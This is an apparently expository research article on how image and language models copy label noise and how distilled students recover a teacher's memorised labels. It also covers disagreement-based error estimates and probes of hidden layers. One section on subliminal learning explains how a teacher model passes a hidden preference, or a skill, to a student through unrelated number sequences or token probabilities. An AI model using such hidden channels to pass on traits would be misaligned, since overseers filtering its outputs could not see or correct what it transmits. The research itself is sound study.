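The result is less surprising for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If the classifier can distinguish cats from other animals, the nearest neighbour of a new cat is usually a cat. About 30% of the training cats are labelled "object", so about 30% of new cats get that label too.

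Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for this classifier, assuming also that the nearest neighbours of random test pictures are close to a random sample of the data. This assumption prevents a few unusual training pictures from supplying most of the labels. The proof first replaces the test picture's group with its neighbour's group, and the two differ at most a share ε of the time. It then replaces the neighbour with a random picture. If the second step changes the distribution by at most δ, the total error is at most ε + δ.

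There is no such proof for deep networks, but the comparison helps to explain when the copying stops. Suppose the classifier takes a majority vote among the 15 nearest neighbours, all of them cats whose labels each had an independent 30% chance of being flipped. It mislabels a new cat only if at least eight of the 15 labels are wrong, which happens for about 5% of new cats. Similarly, Nakkiran and Bansal found that groups of networks that vote come much closer to the best possible classifier than a single network does.

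### Early stopping and regularisation

A network that stops training early has not yet fitted the wrong labels, so it repeats few of those errors on held-out data. Nakkiran and Bansal found that as a network fitted more of the deliberately flipped labels in the CIFAR-10 training set over the course of training, it made more of the same errors on test pictures. In a different kind of classifier, trained on handwritten digits, stronger regularisation similarly reduced the copied errors on both training and test data, and brought the classifier closer to the best possible one.

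This may be why some networks copy much less. In the label-swap audit experiments on CIFAR-10, the networks' disagreement with noisy held-out labels exceeded the noise rate by less than 4 points. A fifth of the labels had been changed at random, so full copying would have added about 16 points. The networks started from ImageNet weights, which may also have made them less sensitive to the noise.

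### From decisions to probabilities

Nakkiran and Bansal used only the networks' final answers, so their results do not directly show what happens to wrong-answer probabilities. The theory is fairly simple if annotators' mistakes depend only on the true class. Let rᵢⱼ be the share of class i that has the label j in the training set. A network that learned the label frequencies exactly would give label j the probability

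q̃ⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability it would have given class i after learning from correct labels. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves a two-class version, in which noise shrinks the original probability and adds a constant.

Suppose a network trained on correct labels would give probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "lorry", but annotators labelled 10% of the cats as lorries. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.81, "dog" stays at 0.08 and "lorry" rises to 0.11. The top answer is still right, but "lorry" now ranks above "dog", as it would if annotators had mislabelled any more than about 7% of the cats this way. Regularisation can therefore remove the noise from a network's top answers without removing it from the order of the wrong answers.

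Real networks only approximate this. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate the flip rates from softmax outputs. For each class, they found a picture that the network assigned to that class with very high probability, and used its probabilities for the other classes as the flip rates. They corrected the training loss with these rates and retrained. On CIFAR-10, with 60% of the labels flipped in each affected class, the correction raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 53.6% to 77.6%. With the true flip rates, accuracy reached 87.6%.

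The outputs evidently contained much of the information about the flips, though estimation was harder on CIFAR-100. This is only indirect evidence about held-out pictures, because most of the pictures used to estimate the rates came from the training set. The flips were also between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which a network might confuse even without wrong labels.

In a preliminary test, Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 classifiers on samples of handwritten digits in which 40% of the 0s had the label "1", and treated the share of classifiers that chose each answer as a probability. On average, these shares differed from the noisy label frequencies by 0.036 in total variation distance, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. This small distance is weak evidence that the classifiers reproduced the noise, because only about a tenth of the test digits are 0s.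 A group that ignored the flips and made no other errors would have averaged about 0.04.

There is also evidence that the probabilities misstate the flip rates. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) reports that a small network trained on artificial data with three classes was far more overconfident when the labels were noisy than when they were correct. If 30% of the examples in every class are mislabelled, spread evenly over the other classes, no accurate probability can exceed 0.7, but an overconfident network may still give 0.99. *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) reports similar overconfidence on CIFAR-10 test images, even for a training method designed to cope with noise. *Estimating Noisy Class Posterior with Part-level Labels for Noisy Label Learning*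 (2024) calls errors in these probabilities an unresolved bottleneck.

Overconfidence alone doesn't necessarily change the order of the wrong answers, but none of these experiments evaluated that order on held-out pictures. Wrong labels probably move "lorry" up the ranking for new pictures of cats, but only a direct test would show by how much.

### What an observer would get wrong

The flipped-cats network misclassifies cats as objects far more often than dogs or horses because of noise in its training labels. Someone who saw only its test errors might conclude instead that the network represents cats as similar to objects, perhaps because people photograph cats on sofas.

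Comparison with human votes would expose a flip from "cat" to "lorry", which people rarely confuse, but it could miss a flip from "cat" to "dog", and the wrong labels might even raise the network's score. Comparing two networks trained on separate halves of the data would not help much, because both halves contain the flips. If the flips are random, shuffling within classes should show that the two networks agree only about cats in general. But if annotators mostly mislabelled dark or blurred cats, the networks could also agree about individual pictures.

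The experiment also shows that memorised labels can affect new pictures. Nothing in the training pictures indicates which cats have the wrong label, so the network has to memorise those labels one by one. Yet the rate of wrong labels carries over to cats it has never seen.

### Planting a known flip

A researcher can measure how strongly a training recipe copies label noise by adding some on purpose:

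1. Choose two classes that the network rarely confuses, such as "cat" and "lorry".
2. In a copy of the training data, change a random 30% of the cat labels to "lorry". Leave the held-out labels alone.
3. Train networks on the original data and on the altered copy, with the same settings and several sets of starting weights.
4. Count how many held-out cats each network calls lorries, and compute

share of the flip copied = (rate with the flip − rate without it) / planted rate

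5. Repeat the calculation with the average probability of "lorry" in place of the rate, and record how often "lorry" ranks first among the wrong answers.
6. Repeat with a lower planted rate, such as 5% or 10%, which is closer to the noise in many real datasets.

Suppose that out of 1,000 held-out cats, the ordinary network labels 5 as lorries and the network trained with planted flips labels 280 as lorries. The share copied is (0.280 − 0.005) / 0.3, or about 92%. Sampling error alone makes this figure uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. A share near zero shows that this kind of noise doesn't affect the network's decisions, but it may still have changed the probabilities.

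The result describes the training recipe and doesn't show whether the original labels are wrong, so someone also has to check a sample of them by hand. For example, a network may call 4% of held-out birds airplanes. If a check of 1,000 training pictures labelled "airplane" finds two birds, and the classes are equally common, then about 0.2% of birds are mislabelled as airplanes. Even if the network copied this noise in full, that would explain only 0.2 of the 4 percentage points, so something else, such as blue sky in the pictures, must explain most of the errors.

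Randomly flipped labels only partly resemble real mistakes, which tend to fall on ambiguous pictures. If annotators mislabel dark cats most often, the network can learn to associate darkness with the wrong label. A second experiment that flips labels only on dark cats would test this. The most direct way to check a suspicious confusion is to correct the labels, retrain, and see whether the confusion disappears.

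### When retraining is impossible

Retraining requires the original data, which many developers do not release, and may cost too much for a large model. If the data are available, a researcher can still estimate the flip rates by hand. Patrini and colleagues did something similar for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures, by comparing its noisy labels with curated ones for 50,000 pictures. Automatic methods can suggest which labels to check, but they miss some errors when the predicted probabilities are inaccurate (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021).

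Another option is to flip labels on purpose in a smaller model's training data, but this may understate the copying. Nakkiran and Bansal found that the flipped-cats result did not hold for a simple network with an error rate of about 37% on ordinary CIFAR-10. That network could not tell cats from dogs well enough to treat cats differently.

Without further assumptions, label noise can't be separated from similarity between classes using the model's outputs alone. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama point out that different combinations of flip rates and original probabilities can give identical outputs. For example, a network may give "lorry" a probability of 0.1 for a cat because some cats were labelled as lorries in training, or because it relies on a feature that cats and lorries share.

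*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the usual assumption that some pictures, called anchor points, belong to their class with certainty. A researcher could collect a few hundred pictures of cats that nobody would mistake for anything else. If the model gives "lorry" a similar, sizeable probability on all of them, wrong training labels are a plausible cause, because resemblance to a lorry would probably vary from picture to picture. This evidence is only suggestive, since the model may use features that people overlook. A researcher without access to the training labels should state that any claim about what the model treats as similar assumes those labels are sound.

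### Disagreement between two networks

Nakkiran and Bansal also found that two networks trained on separate data agree with each other on test pictures about as often as each one is right, so their rate of disagreement can be used to estimate their error rate without labelled test pictures. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for networks trained on identical data. Two networks that each have an error rate of ε could disagree at any rate from 0, when they make identical errors, to 2ε, but in practice the rate was close to ε.

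The table shows averages in per cent for 100 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Difference between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training pictures only | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the training pictures only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Jiang and colleagues explained this by calibration. In a large group of networks trained in the same way, suppose a share q answers "cat" for a given picture and the rest answer "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree on such a picture with probability 2q(1 − q). If the group is well calibrated, a share q of all such pictures really are cats. A random network is wrong on a share 1 − q of the cats and a share q of the dogs, so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q).

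The equality holds on average but can fail badly for individual pictures. In one of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, agreement and accuracy differed by 0.8 points over the whole test set, but by an average of 13.3 points on individual pictures.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the explanation is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, and was worse overall on a test set that included pictures from ImageNet. Test error still rose almost in proportion to disagreement, so this relationship may be more dependable than the explanation for it.

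However, the match does not hold under every change of data. Jiang and colleagues tested pretrained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. The match failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

Wrong training labels can also make the rate at which two networks disagree differ from their error rate. Suppose 30% of the cats in the training data are labelled as objects, and two networks trained on it each call an independent, random 30% of held-out cats objects. Each network is wrong on 30% of those cats, but the two disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Each network's error rate would also be 42% if the held-out labels had the same random flips as the training labels. Disagreement therefore estimates a network's error rate against labels as noisy as its training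 labels, which can differ from its error rate against the correct labels.

Comparing which cats the two networks get wrong is more informative. If each network's mistakes in calling a cat an object are independent of the other's, their errors overlap on only 9% of the cats. If both rely on a shared feature, such as a sofa in the background, the overlap could approach 30%. A large overlap is evidence against random flips. A small overlap is weaker evidence for random flips, because networks trained on correct labels also make many of their errors on different pictures.

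## When soft labels carry memorised data

In the flipped-cats experiment, the memorised labels affected only how often the network mislabelled new pictures, so its errors didn't reveal which training cats had the wrong label. Soft labels can reveal more. Behrens and Zdeborová trained students on a teacher's soft labels for some examples and found that the students could then recover labels the teacher had memorised for others. Many of their experiments used random labels, which have no pattern to generalise, so any student accuracy above chance had to come from labels the teacher had memorised.

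"Held-out" can mean two different things in this design, because there are three groups of examples:

| Examples | Did the teacher train on them? | Did the student train on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | Yes, with the teacher's soft labels |
| Hidden | Yes | No |
| Unseen | No | No |

Only the unseen examples are new to both models. The hidden examples are new to the student, but the teacher has memorised their labels, and the student may do well on them for that reason alone.

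### Recovering random labels

In the simplest experiment, the examples were points on a plane, each with one of three labels chosen at random. The teacher, a network with 100 hidden units, learned every label. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points got about 50% of the labels it had not seen right. A student trained on ordinary labels for the same points got about 30%, no better than guessing. With 20 classes, a larger network and a temperature of 20, the student trained on soft labels got about 66% and the other about 6%.

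This is possible because the teacher has one set of weights, fitted to all the points together. If a hidden point had had a different label, training would have produced slightly different weights, and therefore slightly different probabilities for the other points. The soft labels of the shared points therefore depend on the labels of the hidden ones, while the ordinary labels do not, because each was chosen independently at random.

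Behrens and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each example was a sequence of three random numbers with a label chosen at random from 1,000 classes. The teacher trained on 6,000 sequences, and the students trained on its soft labels at temperature 20.

| Share of the sequences the student saw | Hidden sequences | Student's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
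| 20% | 4,800 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 52.4% |
| 80% | 1,200 | 65.2% |

The last student recovered about 780 of the 1,200 hidden labels, or 65%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

### The linear case

With a linear model and two classes, it is possible to calculate when a student can recover every hidden label. Suppose that each input is a list of 1,000 random numbers and that a coin toss decides its label. The teacher multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

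z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

One logit, z, is enough for two classes because the probabilities depend only on the difference between two logits. The teacher chooses the first class if z is positive and the second if it is negative. The trained weights give z the right sign for all 1,500 training examples.

The student receives 80% of these examples, each with the teacher's logit, which gives it 1,200 equations in 1,000 unknown weights. Since the inputs are random, the only solution is the teacher's own weights. The student can then compute the logits of the 300 hidden examples, and their signs are the labels that the teacher memorised. Ordinary labels would give the student only the signs of the 1,200 logits. Many different weights fit those signs, and the signs contain no information about the other coin tosses, so the student would get about 150 of the 300 labels right by luck.

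Full recovery requires two conditions. For n examples in d dimensions, of which the student sees a share ρ, they are

ρn ≥ d (the student has enough equations)

n ≤ 2d (the teacher can memorise all the labels)

The second condition comes from Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem that a linear classifier can fit random two-way labels for up to about two examples per dimension. Together, the conditions imply that ρ must be at least one half. For a student that sees 80% of the data, full recovery should begin at 1.25 examples per dimension. In an experiment with 1,600 dimensions, Behrens and Zdeborová found that it began at about 1.26, and that the teacher could no longer memorise all its labels beyond about 1.96.

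The student does less well outside these limits. With 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, it would have 800 equations, too few to determine the weights, though it might still do better than chance on the hidden labels. With 2,500 examples, it could recover the teacher's weights exactly, but the teacher would get some of the labels wrong.

With more classes, a student could recover everything the teacher memorised from a smaller share of the data. Each soft label contains a number for every class, so the student needs about as many examples as it would with fewer classes, while the number of examples the teacher can memorise grows almost in proportion to the number of classes.

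The two-class case also shows that memorised labels can leak without a ranking of wrong answers. There is only one wrong answer, so the labels must leak through the exact size of its probability. With more classes, the order of the wrong answers may carry part of the information, but Behrens and Zdeborová did not test it separately.

Counting equations is less helpful with networks that have hidden layers, because training may settle on a different solution. In one experiment, the teacher had 500 hidden units and memorised 100,000 examples in 100 classes, and the student trained on 65% of them. For a while, the student did not fit all of its own examples or all of the held-out ones. Then its accuracy on both jumped to 100%, at about the time its outputs began to match the teacher's. Behrens and Zdeborová concluded that the student could either memorise the soft labels, which leaked some of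 the held-out labels, or reproduce the teacher's whole function, which leaked all of them.

### Temperature, small probabilities and shuffled labels

Students usually train on probabilities, and the temperature determines how much information about the logits they retain. Suppose the linear teacher gives two examples logits of 5 and 8. At temperature 10, the probabilities of the first class are 0.62 and 0.69, which a student can easily tell apart. At temperature 0.1, both are so close to 1 that a computer would normally round them to 1, so the student in effect has ordinary labels. At temperature 1,000, they are 0.501 and 0.502, and the difference is hard to learn from. The leak is therefore strongest at fairly high temperatures, such as the 10 and 20 in these experiments. Hinton and colleagues also used a temperature of 20 on MNIST, so a setting that helps a student learn general patterns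 can also expose memorised labels.

The smallest probabilities matter more for memorised data than in ordinary distillation. Tang, Shivanna and colleagues found that students trained on CIFAR-100 images did just as well when the teacher's 75 lowest probabilities were all equal. But in the random-label experiments with 100 classes, setting only the lowest probability to zero did serious damage in cases where the student would otherwise have recovered the whole teacher, and setting the lowest 10 or 50 to zero did more. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the common practice of keeping only the top few probabilities may therefore fail to pass on memorised information.

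The experiment probably exaggerates how much information the lowest probabilities contain. Setting a target to zero removes the teacher's value, but it also trains the student to treat that class as impossible, even though at temperature 20 the teacher may have given it nearly as much probability as many of the others. Making the lowest probabilities equal to one another would have been a fairer test.

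The memorised labels of a class leaked largely through the probability it received as a wrong answer on examples of other classes. When Behrens and Zdeborová removed all examples of one class from the student's training set, the student still recovered most of that class's hidden labels, much as Hinton's student had recognised 3s without seeing any. When they instead kept those examples but set the class's probability to zero in the soft labels for every other class, the student's accuracy on that class's hidden examples collapsed, while its accuracy on the other classes barely changed.

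They also shuffled the soft labels within each class, so each shared example kept the right top answer but got another example's probabilities. In the linear case, this would pair each equation's inputs with the wrong logit, making it impossible to solve for the teacher's weights. At a very low temperature, the shuffle changes almost nothing because all the soft labels in a class are nearly identical.

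The shuffle helped to explain the sudden jump in accuracy in the larger network. Before the jump, the student was about as accurate on its training examples as a student with shuffled labels was on its own. Real and shuffled details were equally hard to fit at that stage, so the student was apparently memorising the details of the soft labels as arbitrary numbers. It found the single function that had produced them all only later.

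### Teachers that memorise and teachers that generalise

A network can only memorise random labels, but in most real tasks it can also generalise. Behrens and Zdeborová therefore also used modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained the teacher, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Such a network fits its training sums long before it can do new ones, so stopping training at different times gives teachers that have memorised the same sums but generalised to different degrees.

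The first teacher could do very few unseen sums, the second slightly more, and the third all of them. At temperature 10, students of the first teacher were more accurate on hidden sums than on unseen ones. With enough soft labels they got every hidden sum right, but on the unseen sums they only matched their teacher. They had recovered the teacher's memorised answers without learning to add. Students of the third teacher learned to add almost at once and from fewer examples.

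Training on the soft labels of the first two teachers also stopped students from discovering the rule. At temperature 10, students failed to generalise even after training for five times as long as the teacher. At temperature 0.1, where soft labels are almost the same as ordinary ones, students that saw enough sums could learn the rule and outperform these teachers. A student can therefore reproduce its teacher's probabilities very closely because it has copied what the teacher memorised, and this copying can make it worse at the task.

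### A test for leaked labels

The gap between hidden and unseen examples can serve as a test on ordinary data too:

1. Group near-duplicates, then split the examples at random into shared, hidden and unseen ones.
2. Train the teacher on the shared and hidden examples.
3. Train the student on the teacher's soft labels for the shared examples only.
4. Measure the accuracy of both models on the hidden and unseen examples, and compute

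share of memorisation passed on = (student's accuracy on hidden examples − on unseen examples) / (teacher's accuracy on hidden examples − on unseen examples)

5. Repeat with a student trained on ordinary labels, and with one trained on soft labels shuffled within each class.

Suppose the teacher gets 100% of the hidden pictures right and 75% of the unseen ones, and the student gets 79% and 74%. The teacher's gap is 25 points and the student's is 5, so the share is 20%. With 5,000 pictures in each group, sampling error makes the student's gap uncertain by about 1.7 points either way. The student trained with ordinary labels should have no gap, because nothing in its training depends on the hidden labels. If it has one, the split was probably not random, or near-duplicates of the hidden pictures are in the shared group. If shuffling the soft labels removes the gap, the leak depended on matching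 each soft label to its own picture.

This test has little to detect in most ordinary photographs, because a student can usually label them without help. Planting wrong labels makes it more sensitive. The researcher chooses 1,000 pictures, half of them hidden and half unseen, and gives each a random wrong label. The teacher trains on the planted labels of the hidden pictures, but no model trains on those of the unseen ones. The researcher counts how often the planted label ranks first among the student's wrong answers. With ten classes and no leak, this should happen about one time in nine in both groups. A higher rate for the hidden pictures would show that memorised labels had influenced the student's ranking, even if its top answers were all correct. General copying of label noise can't explain the difference, because it would affect both groups equally.

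The formula only works if the teacher has memorised something. The third modular-addition teacher was equally accurate on hidden and unseen sums, so the denominator would be zero. A student with no gap is also weak evidence that the soft labels contain no memorised data, because the student may have been too small, or have seen too few soft labels, to recover any.

### How far the result extends

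Nearly all of this evidence comes from synthetic data and small models. The teachers trained on random labels had only memorised them, whereas a teacher trained on photographs mostly learns patterns and memorises the exceptions. Behrens and Zdeborová did not study how well memorised labels leak when the teacher has also learned patterns.

An experiment with real text found that a student model inherited very little of its teacher's memorised data. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages from the web. They trained a student with 1.4 billion parameters on the teacher's soft labels for the same passages, and a baseline model of the same size in the ordinary way. A model counted as having memorised a passage if, given the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments),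 it produced exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, the student had memorised only 18.

The experiment suggests that training on soft labels need not pass on much of a teacher's memory when there are general patterns to learn. However, the student had seen all these passages, so the experiment doesn't test whether soft labels can pass on data the student hasn't seen. A model could also retain a good deal about a passage without reproducing 50 tokens exactly. Higher temperatures reduced memorisation here, which seems to contradict the random-label results. The results probably differ because the experiments measured different things. A higher temperature lowers the target probability of the actual next token, so training pushes the student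 less strongly towards memorising the passage. In the random-label experiments, the student had to use small differences between probabilities to infer answers it had never seen, and a higher temperature made those differences larger.

Behrens and Zdeborová took all their soft labels from the teacher's own training examples, so their experiments do not directly test wrong-answer probabilities on held-out examples. For a linear teacher, the logits for any 1,000 new random inputs would also give 1,000 equations, and solving them for the weights would reveal all 1,500 memorised labels. Probabilities on examples outside the teacher's training set can therefore contain memorised data in principle. This method cannot be relied on to recover the weights of a large network, and the experiments do not show how much memorised data such a network's outputs on new examples would reveal.

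### Subliminal learning

Soft labels can also pass on something unrelated to the examples they describe, which Alex Cloud and collaborators reported in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, train a student on the rest without the instruction, and ask the student for its favourite animal. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, by Li and colleagues, reports one such experiment in which the student answered "cat" 91.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction.

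That student learned from numbers the teacher wrote, not from the teacher's probabilities. The version with handwritten digits is closer to distillation. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify digits with the first ten. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only to match the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times. The students classified 55.3% of real test digits correctly on average, though they had never trained on images of digits.

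A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights from learning the digits, and let J be the table of how strongly each extra output responds to each weight for a given input. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

step = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

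Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative for any input, whatever the outputs stand for, so the first step moves the student in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. Cloud and collaborators proved a general version of this for a single step. Kitkana and Arora tested whether the effect lasts, and found that over the whole of training the student's steps tended very slightly in the direction that improves digit classification. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to chance (10.1%), but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well.

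If the student starts from different weights, its outputs also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to digits, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the digit experiment by Li and colleagues, accuracy was 75.2% with shared starting weights and 9.5% with different ones. But *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that not all the weights have to match. The student had new random weights in its hidden layers and shared only the output layers with the teacher. It still learned to classify digits when it had enough extra outputs, but its accuracy stayed at chance when the output layer for the ten digits was new and random.

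In language models, the effect depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, and it was sensitive to the prompt. One student chose "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt it had seen in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, pretraining data and designs. Transfer was much weaker between different models than between copies of the same one when students learned from numbers the teacher had written, but copies had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities.

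Part of the reason may be that the probabilities reveal the trait more directly. In these experiments, the student wrote ordinary text without animal words, and the teacher gave a probability to every token that could come next. A teacher that preferred bears had bear-related tokens among its ten most probable far more often than the original model did. When Tang and colleagues trained students on only the top ten tokens, excluding animal names, transfer fell sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model. A preference can therefore spread through the probabilities of words that never appear in the text.

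The probabilities can also carry a skill. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. On new inputs, its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the correct answers. They then trained a student, starting from the same original model, on the teacher's 32 highest probabilities at each position in unrelated text with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for the best linear formula fitted to the real data. The predictions of a student trained on the words the teacher had chosen explained none of it. The test inputs were new to both models, so the first student had learned part of a rule that the teacher had generalised, rather than recovered memorised labels. The effect was weaker with two other random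 networks.

Subliminal learning also complicates the test for leaked labels, because a student that shares the teacher's starting weights may learn from soft labels in a way that other students can't. The teacher and students in the GPT-2 experiment started from the same pretrained model, which may have contributed to the 65.2%. Shared starting weights can't explain the linear result, because the equations there have only one solution, whatever weights the student starts with. A researcher who finds a gap between hidden and unseen examples should therefore repeat the test with a student that has different starting weights, including a new output layer.

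## Comparing the output with the model's internal layers

A teacher's soft labels can reveal much of what it has memorised, but they may still leave out part of what it has learned. On the completeness reading of the original claim, the probabilities leave out nothing important. Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations of one of the model's layers instead of the model's output. If a probe does much better than the output on held-out examples, the layer contains useful information that the output doesn't show.

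Networks trained on partly wrong labels are useful for this comparison because they do badly on held-out pictures with correct labels. Their inner layers may no longer separate the classes, or may still separate them while the last layer reproduces the label noise.

### The subspace probe

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained several kinds of image network on shuffled labels. At 80% shuffling, each training picture had an 80% chance of getting a new label drawn at random from all the classes. Some pictures drew their original label, so with ten classes about 72% of the labels were wrong. They trained each network until it fitted almost every label or reached 500 epochs. They didn't use dropout or early stopping, so even the networks trained on true labels were less accurate than usual.

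Their probe works on one layer at a time:

1. Run every training picture labelled "cat" through the network, including the wrongly labelled ones, and record the layer's activations. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
2. Add the negative of each point, which centres the set on the origin.
3. Find the directions in which the points vary most, and keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variation. Together they form the "cat" subspace, a flat slice through the origin.
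4. Do the same for every other class.
5. For a held-out picture, find the closest point to its activations in each subspace, and measure the angle between the two. The class with the smallest angle is the probe's answer.

For example, suppose a layer has three units, and that the "cat" subspace is the floor of a room and the "lorry" subspace is one of the walls. If a picture produces the activations (3, 2, 1), the closest point on the floor is (3, 2, 0), at an angle of 15.5°, and the closest point on the wall is (3, 0, 1), at 32.3°. The angle to the floor is smaller, so the probe classifies the picture as "cat". The probe uses only the same noisy labels as the network, not the true ones.

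The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out pictures, averaged over three training runs. MLP and CNN are small networks, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothes.

| Network and pictures | Output, true labels | Output, 80% shuffled | Probe, 80% shuffled | Relative gain from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 97.9 | 32.1 | 83.4 | 160% |
| CNN, MNIST | 99.2 | 28.3 | 85.2 | 201% |
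| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7 | 25.6 | 73.9 | 189% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 43.9 | 119% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 45% |

The relative gains are hard to interpret without the accuracies. A gain of 119% for ResNet-18 means that the probe got 43.9% of the pictures right instead of 20.0%, still far below the 80.0% of a network trained on true labels. For AlexNet, a gain of 45% amounts to 1.5 percentage points. The gains also depend on the amount of noise. At 20% shuffling, the ResNet-18 probe did no better than the output, scoring 67.1% against 67.4%. The probe's figures are for the best layer, which Ketha and Ramaswamy chose by its accuracy on the test pictures, so they slightly overstate its accuracy.

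Simple averaging may explain much of the difference. At 80% shuffling with ten classes, 28% of the pictures labelled "cat" really are cats, and each other class makes up 8%. A network that reproduced these label frequencies would be right about 28% of the time, close to the accuracy of the smaller networks in the table. The probe pools thousands of pictures for each label, so the cats outweigh every other class, much as a vote among many nearest neighbours suppresses random noise. Two other results fit this explanation. Subspaces with only one direction often did better than those covering 99% of the variation, and a much simpler probe, which compares a picture with the average activations for each label, did about as well overall.

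### Does the probe do the learning?

The main objection to probes is that they can learn the task themselves. If a layer passed on the picture unchanged, a powerful enough probe could still learn to recognise a cat from it. The probe's accuracy would then reflect its own training rather than anything the network had learned.

This problem shows up in the results at 100% shuffling, where the training labels contained no information about which digits belong together and the MLP's output was at chance. When Ketha and Ramaswamy built the subspaces from the true labels, the probe still classified 95% of the test digits correctly, so the information about the classes must have come from those labels.

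A second experiment shows that probes can also memorise. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on true labels, then built probes from shuffled labels. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the probe fitted most of the shuffled labels, even though the network was never trained on them. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class and some of AlexNet's layers have 4,096 units, so a class's subspace can almost contain every picture used to build it. A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is therefore poor evidence of what the network has learned.

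The most useful control is to run the same probe on a network with random starting weights. An untrained layer still tends to give similar activations to similar pictures, and the probe can use this. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that, except at low levels of shuffling, a probe on an untrained network was more accurate than the trained network's output. In most cases a probe on the trained network was more accurate still, which suggests that training had contributed to the probe's accuracy. The MLP on MNIST at 80% shuffling was an exception, so the rise from 32.1% for its output to 83.4% for the probe is not evidence that the network had learned to recognise digits.

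The ResNet-18 result is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) report that the probe worked best on the earliest layers, which have 16,384 units each. At the higher levels of shuffling, the probe on these layers was more accurate before the network was trained than the network's output ever became. On the first of these layers, the probe's accuracy stayed almost flat throughout training. Most of the 43.9% was probably available before training.

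### Moving the hidden ability into the output

The follow-up also tracked the accuracy of the output and the probe during training. As usual with noisy labels, the output's accuracy on held-out pictures peaked early. In most of the networks, the probe's accuracy rose and peaked at about the same time. After the peak, the probe's accuracy fell less than the output's, and in the best layers it levelled off well above it. So the hidden ability is mostly left over from early training, and saving the network at its peak may be simpler than probing it later. For the MLP on MNIST, the output's peak accuracy was over 90% even with 80% shuffling, which is higher than the probe's accuracy after full training.

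Ketha and Ramaswamy then tried to give the network's output the same ability as the probe. They first proved that the subspace probe is quadratic, because its score for each class is a sum of squares, which a network's last layer cannot compute. So they designed a linear probe that keeps only the main direction for each class, pointed towards the class's average activation. This probe scores a picture for each class by how far the picture's activations extend in that direction.

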